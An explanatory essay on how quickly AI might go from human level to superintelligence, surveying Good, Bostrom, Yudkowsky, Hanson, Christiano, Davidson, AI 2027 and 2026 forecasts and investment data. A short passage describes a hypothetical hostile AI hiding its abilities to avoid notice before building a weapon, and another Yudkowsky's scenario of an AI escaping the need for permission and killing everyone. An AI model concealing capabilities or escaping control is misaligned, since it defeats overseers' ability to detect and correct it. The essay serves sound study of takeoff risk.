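# Will AI go from human level to superintelligence suddenly, and what would ordinary users notice?

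## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matches skilled people at intellectual work to AI that far exceeds them. The transition might take days, a few years, or so long that "takeoff" is the wrong word. Its length would determine how much time people had to notice and react.

Human-level AI means AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person across most fields, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Writers define both terms differently, which can greatly change how fast takeoff appears to be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans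 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. Measuring takeoff from the second date instead of the first moves the starting point by 69 years and would give a very different result.

The end point of takeoff, superintelligence, is defined just as loosely. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that it means a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's definition is much less demanding. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he uses the word for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The transition from human level to superintelligence is shorter under Patel's definition than under Chalmers's, partly because it ends at a lower level of ability.

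The usual reason to expect a fast transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even to cases where humans still do almost all the work, and to cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop speeds up AI progress so much that years of progress happen in months or less, so self-improvement can occur without an explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the condition that past some point the process no longer needs people, and reports that AI researchers disagree about whether such an explosion is possible.

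### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The argument for an explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People build a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task.
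2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. People designed this machine. A design beyond anything people could manage is therefore also better than the machine itself.
4. The successor is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to whatever it designs.

The result, in Good's phrase, is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good wrote down the opening steps and the conclusion. Chalmers supplied the third step, and Ord points out that Good left the repetition in the fourth step implicit. Good also guessed that if a machine with ordinary human intellect were possible, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for twice the money, but he gave no calculation. He expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which is a reason to distrust his dates but not his argument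 about what happens after such a machine exists.

The fourth step in Good's argument needs a premise he never stated, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. The first three steps imply only that the machine can design something better than itself, not that the improvement will be as large as the last one, or that the one after that will be. Chalmers calls a version of the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and treats it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

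Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one before, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as capable as the first. But suppose returns diminish in the way Chalmers describes, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if the improvements continue forever. Both cases satisfy the first three steps of Good's argument, but only the first is an explosion.

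Chalmers notes that the premise could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. But the premise only has to hold for enough steps to get from human level to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. One can apply it to programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers, and then ask which other abilities would rise too. That question matters in practice because an explosion in programming ability might not bring wisdom with it.

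Even if we grant its premise, Good's argument doesn't specify how long the gains would take. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example takes two years, the hundredfold gain takes 98 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. If each takes a month, the gain takes about four years. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time", and thinks most modelling has neglected it.

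### Fast and sudden are different things

People tend to confuse three questions: whether a takeoff happens at all, how long it takes, and whether AI capabilities jump or rise smoothly. Common terms add to the confusion. The glossary of AISafety.info, an introductory site, defines a "hard takeoff" as one that is both quick and sudden, and "FOOM" means roughly the same. But speed and continuity are separate, according to the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, because a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can include surprising breakthroughs.

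An AI system can improve very quickly without a breakthrough or a sudden jump. If its capability, on some sensible scale, doubled every month at a steady rate, it would never improve by more than about 2.3% in a day, but after a year it would be 4,096 times as capable. By contrast, a system that stood still for ten years, gained 50% overnight, and then stood still for another ten would have jumped suddenly, but after two decades it would be only 50% more capable than when it started.

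Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to show that continuous change can still be steep. Every spot on the mountain's face is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* gives a reason to expect similarly steep AI progress, without requiring a leap at any single step. A company whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and if those AI workers did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

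Progress that looks smooth inside a company can look like a series of jumps from outside. If the company with the monthly doublings released a new version every three months, its customers would get an eightfold improvement each time, with no improvement in between.

"Sudden" also has a mathematical sense, which causes some confusion. Chalmers discusses a "speed explosion", an old idea in which AI designs faster computers, which speed up the AI. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Those times add up to four years, so the model gives an infinite speed at the end of year four. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, though some writers treat all such growth as if it must. For example, a quantity that squares itself every year goes 2, 4,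 16, 256, 65,536. It eventually exceeds any exponential, but its value is finite on every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The models are supposed to fit for a while and then break down, and a great deal could happen before they do.

### Three yardsticks

How fast a takeoff looks also depends on what one measures. The obvious measure is AI capability, meaning what the systems can do. Another is world economic output, which statisticians already track. Common definitions use different measures. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoff speeds by clock time, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses doublings of world output.

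The forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI would spend some months improving itself, while physical technology hardly moved, and that technologies centuries away at human rates would then arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating all the physical work that goes into making AI, so the physical signs come earlier and the change is more gradual, though the world still becomes unrecognisable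 within a matter of years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

In the early months of a fast takeoff, AI capability would be growing explosively, but battery performance and world output would have barely changed. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives reasons why this lag might last for years. Firms have to design and test new products, build factories, and displace competitors whose factories are already paid for. High prices could also add to the lag. In one of the essay's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking, which is cheap enough to change politics but much too expensive to replace most workers.

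*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also explains the reverse mismatch, in which steady growth in AI can look sudden in the economy as a whole. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and trebles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World growth is then 3.2% in the first year, 4.7% in the third, 16% in the fifth and 78% in the seventh. An economist who watched only the total would see little change for three years and then unprecedented growth, even though AI output had been trebling all along.

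History offers weak evidence that a decisive change may have come long before it showed up in economic statistics. *Against GDP* observes that by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, whereas growth in world output only picked up around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the following two centuries. The essay's author conceded that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to.

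Output and physical technology are closer to everyday life than capability scores are, so they are the natural measures of what ordinary people would notice, but they would show rapid gains late. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early indicator of such gains, and only AI companies are well placed to track it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

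The best public models now work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluator METR measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2025 that horizon was about two hours and 42 minutes for a leading OpenAI model, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. A year later METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The leading companies also hold stronger models than the ones they release. Patel, who earlier this year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,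 There’s No Time*, collects similar changes of mind from other forecasters, along with replies from many sceptics who have not changed their views.

There are roughly three views about what comes next. Some people expect a sudden jump, in which AI that can do AI research improves itself to superintelligence in days to months. Others expect AI to reach superintelligence over a few years, through continuous progress that is very fast but visible as it happens. A third group doubts that self-improvement will become a runaway process at all, a view the futurist Ramez Naam argues for in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

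## The case for a sudden jump

The best-known case for a sudden jump is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three speeds at which AI could go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to set up new institutions. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could react but would have little time to plan. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and could be over before most people knew it had started. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

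He broke the speed of a takeoff into two parts:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain takes. Doubling optimisation power doubles the rate of improvement, and so does halving recalcitrance.

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Before then, the effort that goes into improving the system grows only as fast as companies can raise money and hire. He expected this effort, which he called optimisation power, to increase sharply at the crossover, because from then on every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

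He gave several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low at around the same time. Programmers might be missing only one component, and finding it could make a nearly useless system very capable. A machine that could read as well as a person could quickly absorb whole libraries. If software turned out to be the hard part, the world might already have enough computers to run the new system very fast or in many copies.

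The first two reasons look weaker now than they did in 2014. AI systems became useful gradually, through many separate improvements, and they had trained on much of the internet long before they could do a researcher's job. The point about spare computers has held up much better, and most current arguments for a jump start from it.

Under Bostrom's relation, the pattern of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. Suppose that after the crossover the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8). If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows by equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4). If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Like Good's argument, the relation doesn't specify whether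 the first doubling takes a day or a decade, so we need evidence about how hard minds are to improve.

### Brains and chain reactions

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, because the two people's brains have nearly the same design. People tend to picture them at opposite ends of the scale. An AI that improved at a steady pace might spend years below the human range and then cross it in weeks. How quickly AI has actually crossed that range varies a lot from skill to skill.

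In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Farming, science and computers made people more productive but didn't let them enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms their brains run on. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

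Yudkowsky also argues that such changes needn't become much harder as minds get better. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up were exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He admits that this version of the argument is very oversimplified.

The first nuclear reactor shows how such a process can behave differently once it passes a threshold. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Each time they moved it, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. They then pulled it out a final twelve inches, which raised k to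 1.0006. This time the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Someone who only extrapolated from the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as proof that AI will behave like uranium. But in a 2008 debate, he argued that a process that feeds on its own output should usually either die out or grow explosively. It would grow gradually only if its returns diminished in a very particular way.

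I think the reactor is also a good reply to that last argument. Fermi's reaction was growing, but slowly enough to control, because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that with the same neutron multiplication factor (k) and no need for the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than it did. A slow step in a feedback loop can therefore make explosive growth manageable without any finely tuned law. AI development has slow steps too, such as training runs that last months.

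The economist Robin Hanson took the other side in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool pitching an investor. The company plans to build tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

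Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a small group with a few brilliant ideas doesn't get far ahead of everyone else, because good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

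Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the engineers without changing their brains. An AI that improves AI changes the system that makes the improvements. He put most weight on how much past gains help produce the next one, and how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own work.

That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about thousands of small insights. An AI would have to find those too, and a capable brain isn't enough, since people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The debate also mixed up speed with concentration of power. Hanson was largely asking whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else. Even if none could, several companies sharing ideas could still reach superintelligence together within months.

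### What a workforce of copies can do

People who expect a jump now answer Hanson that AI could supply the large community of researchers as well as the brilliant ideas. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The company that trains the first AI able to replace a human researcher will therefore have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as writing 45 trillion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 500,000 tokens as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens is equivalent to 90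 million days of research. If the training run took 90 days, the same computers could then run the model to do the work of roughly a million researchers.

Chan and colleagues reach a larger number by starting from all the computing power a company uses to run its models, a method they take from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, enough for 20 million digital researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people employed by the leading AI companies.

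The copies would also be fast. At 100 tokens a second, a model gets through 500,000 tokens, or one day of a human researcher's work, in about 83 minutes. Running around the clock, each copy does around 17 days of work every day. OpenAI's equivalent of 20 million researchers would be about 1.2 million copies working at that speed.

These numbers are uncertain. The 500,000 figure is the average output of models on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours, whether or not they matched a human's work. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would stop serving its customers. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were much too high. If expert-level AI cost a hundred times as much to run, the company could still have 200,000 researchers.

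Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but having ten times as many wouldn't necessarily speed it up to the same degree. A restaurant that hires ten times as many cooks still has the same ovens, and AI researchers are similarly limited by the computers on which they run experiments.

Suppose that research output grows with the square root of the workforce, because researchers duplicate effort and wait in queues. A thousand times as many researchers would then work about 32 times as fast, and finish ten years of the existing staff's work in under four months. Copying AI systems and running them at high speed would be enough to achieve this, without any self-improvement, provided that experiments can keep up.

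Going further does require the feedback loop and the premise missing from Good's argument. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them, the company gets one large burst of progress, which then fades. That burst might be enough to reach superintelligence or might fall well short, and we can't tell which by counting copies.

AI can take over research one task at a time, so copying also doesn't guarantee that the burst will be sudden. Suppose a project has 100 equally long tasks that must be done in order, and AI does its share instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Automating 50 tasks doubles the project's speed, automating 90 makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 makes it 100 times as fast. Progress could therefore look unremarkable for years, then speed up sharply when AI takes over the last few tasks. A few tasks that are hard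 to automate could delay that speedup.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, turns this argument into a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The first big step is a "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as AI that is as good as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaper.

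AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by March 2027 has an AI that matches the best human coders and works faster. The company runs 200,000 copies, but progress in algorithms speeds up only about fourfold because the AI is still weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running. By September, OpenBrain has an AI that is better at research than any human. It runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human thinking speed, and progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

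The story allows for severe bottlenecks. In it, 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed are equivalent to 15 million people, yet they produce only a 50-fold speed-up. The takeoff is so short because each speed-up in the story brings the next kind of AI within months.

The AI Futures Project was less confident in the dates in *AI 2027* than the title suggests, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Eight months later, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, mainly because the group now expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point.

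The new model also made the conditions for a fast takeoff more explicit. After AI automates coding, the main thing left to improve is "research taste", skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The fastest takeoffs happen when research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In other runs of the model, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power. Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known sudden-takeoff scenario, gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, as it does in the scenario, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

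Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed it partly because of new data and partly because, after seeing a new Claude model, he lowered his estimate of the length of tasks AI would need to handle to automate coding from three years to one.

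The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the AI speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All of them now expect an AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

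Most of these revisions concern when a takeoff would start, not how long it would last. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the group's model less on takeoff speed than on dates. Automated coding could come early and still be followed by several years of difficult research.

### The September 2026 warning

By autumn 2026 the idea had support well beyond its longtime advocates. Chan's colleagues on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that they wrote in a personal capacity.

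The main argument for a sudden jump is that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion even without better chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) analyses this software-only loop, in which AI improves the software used to build better AI. The loop matters because a company can use better software almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

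Chan and colleagues also calculate how progress might accelerate once AI has fully automated the research. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

On these figures the first four doublings take about a year and the ninth takes about two weeks, so progress would feel sudden only towards the end. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff, not a fast one, even though the assumptions favour rapid progress. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. It also uses central estimates of the returns to research, drawn from three fields. For two of those fields, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

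The paper acknowledges these gaps. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. It also says that AI could become superhuman in fields like mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported the paper's authors as saying that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but the paper says only that they could. In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations, which suggests how open the question is.

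Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen, because it could outpace normal lawmaking. They suggest governments consider limits on how fast AI capabilities can rise, ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and secure, isolated networks for some automated research. They also recommend emergency plans for job losses and loss of control, and agreements between countries to share information about incidents. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for example by using badly designed rules to slow down every company except one they favour.

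Their first priority, though, is for governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI. Outsiders would need those figures to tell whether better AI speeds up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down, and companies currently keep most of them private.

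## The case for a fast but continuous rise

Paul Christiano thinks AI will probably transform the world within years, but without any single leap. In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, he expressed this view as a prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

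World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of 2.8% a year, whereas doubling in four years takes about 19% and doubling in one year takes 100%. The "slow takeoff" that Christiano predicts includes a four-year doubling, when the world economy would grow almost seven times as fast as it does today. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

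Growth can be uneven and still meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. An economy that grew by 10%, 15%, 20% and 32% in successive years would double in four years, and could then double again in the fifth. If it grew by 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% instead, it would be only 23% larger after four years, and a doubling in the fifth would count as a fast takeoff. Three years of 3% growth followed by one of 83% would also meet the test, so a slow takeoff in this sense doesn't guarantee four years of obvious warning.

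A fast takeoff would be very unusual by historical standards. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, though, and growth that depended on human workers may be a poor guide to growth that depends on AI.

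### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano's main argument is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine somewhat earlier, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be extremely valuable. If somebody could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on a weaker one that could still transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

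This argument relies on competition. When many companies are spending heavily on a technology, somebody has probably already made any cheap change that would make it ten times better. Christiano thinks AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that leapt ahead of earlier Go programs, was an exception because a large lab had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on.

In 2021, while arguing with Yudkowsky about the post in a long online chat, Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If a system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he said, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first.

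Christiano also expected no great jump at the crossover, Bostrom's term for the point where AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. He guessed that AI's contribution would then be doubling in about a year rather than in weeks. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress every year, while AI produces 25 in the first year and doubles its contribution annually. Total progress is 125 units in the first year, 150 in the second, 200 in the third, when AI matches the researchers, and 300 in the fourth. Progress accelerates throughout, with no sudden jump in the third year. The doubling time could later shrink to six months and then three, so progress might still become extremely fast.

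Christiano did allow for a sudden jump in one case. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that people have, but no chimpanzee has built a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so easy improvements in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI companies will be looking for useful abilities from the start. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company with brilliant products but no sales department. Its sales would leap when it set one up, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before.

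Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to the brain brought new abilities in a huge range of fields, so such changes exist and AI researchers could stumble on one. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that a jump is possible. Commercial AI since 2021 has looked more like Christiano's account, because companies have found customers for successive versions, including ones much weaker than today's.

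### AI that needs permission

Yudkowsky's second reply, which works even if the technology improves smoothly, was that regulation and inertia could keep early AI from having much effect on the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait was for bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly bring it to patients any sooner. Similarly, an AI that could build houses would add little to output where building them is illegal.

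He therefore expected world output to stay on trend, growing by perhaps 5% a year, until some AI became capable enough that it no longer needed anyone's permission. In his scenario, that AI then kills everyone. The company that built it could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after that point.

Christiano doubted that regulation could hold back all at once the improvements AI could make to factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block all of them, but he thought it unlikely that every government would.

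An AI could also hide its abilities so that they don't show up in the statistics. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy would be to look unimpressive for a year. Growth would be lower than expected that year, and there would be no further warnings after that. This worry is much more specific than slow regulators, because it requires an AI that already has such a plan and can hold back without anyone noticing.

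The two of them struggled to find anything to bet on, partly because Yudkowsky's view allowed for almost anything until near the end. But Christiano did name some signs to look for before a takeoff:

- hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research;
- a huge expansion of chip manufacturing that bids up the prices of its inputs;
- soaring valuations of AI companies, which would help to finance trillions of dollars of investment.

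Christiano thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine, but agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

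### Davidson's estimate of three years

Christiano's argument describes the shape of a takeoff better than its length. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson tried to estimate the length with an economic model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they prioritised it. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

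Davidson measured the distance between those points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. His best guess was that training the 100% AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% AI, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly companies would cover that distance:

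1. In a simple calculation where people do all the research, the effective compute in the largest training run grows a little more than threefold a year. A 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.
2. A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
3. Once AI does a growing share of the research, and the resulting economic growth pays for larger training runs, the time falls to about five years.
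4. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about three years. It fell partly because the very largest gaps don't fit with the cases where human-level AI is easy to train, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than about ten months, and a tenth lasted more than 12 years. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after the 100% mark, because by then AI would have increased the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

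The inputs are mostly educated guesses, but the acceleration doesn't depend on getting any one of them exactly right. Astral Codex Ten reports that most changes to the model's settings changed when human-level AI arrived but didn't prevent the explosion. Preventing it took much more severe bottlenecks, a much lower benefit from adding researchers, or several conservative assumptions at once. The model doesn't resolve the disagreement with Yudkowsky, because Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously with research effort. It does show that continuous progress could be very fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 15%, even with no discontinuities.

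Davidson also distinguishes between what AI can do and what people use it for. His three years start when AI *could* automate 20% of tasks, so AI could reach 100% while many firms were still deciding what to do with the 20% version. Yudkowsky's point about slow adoption is therefore compatible with Davidson's forecast, and economic statistics can't show exactly when the three years start.

Some of the model's dates now look too late. It assumed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, and its median date for human-level AI was 2043. The investment boom began long before 2034, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than 2043. If they are right, Davidson's reasoning suggests a takeoff shorter than three years. When human-level AI takes less computing power to train, companies need a smaller increase in computing power to reach it, and they can get more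 of that increase just by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

Davidson has since studied whether software progress alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Other forecasters have found reasons to expect some delay. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also set a minimum of six months on a quarter of his simulated takeoffs to allow for unforeseen delays. His colleague Eli Lifland adjusted toward faster takeoffs because the forecasting model leaves out AI that speeds up the design and production of hardware.

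### When the loop includes factories

In the slow takeoff Ajeya Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, the self-improvement loop has to include the physical work behind AI, such as making chips and building data centres. If so, a government that refuses permits for mines, factories and power stations would also slow AI progress, whereas in Yudkowsky's story slow approvals keep AI out of the economy but don't stop it from improving in a lab. World output also couldn't stay flat while AI improved rapidly, because AI would need much of that output to improve. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can reach superintelligence with roughly the hardware and industry that people have already built.

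The order of events also matters for politics. If an intelligence explosion in software comes first, a country with a six-month lead in AI might end up centuries ahead in weapons technology and could impose its will on the rest. That lead would matter far less if everyone had to build factories first. Cotra adds that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later.

### The boom so far

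Much of the spending that Christiano described has now happened. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, put the major AI firms' investment commitments in 2025 at about $300 billion, for chips, power and specialised labour, with more to come in 2026. It found that demand from AI had raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and that the cost was reaching consumer electronics. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which used a different count, reported that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms are betting heavily on AI's future value, because they risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match their spending.

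AI revenue has also grown quickly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about tenfold a year for several years, and forecasts that this will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Anthropic's growth was much faster than that, although it is for a whole company rather than one product. It also took place over several years and came from products that people were already paying for.

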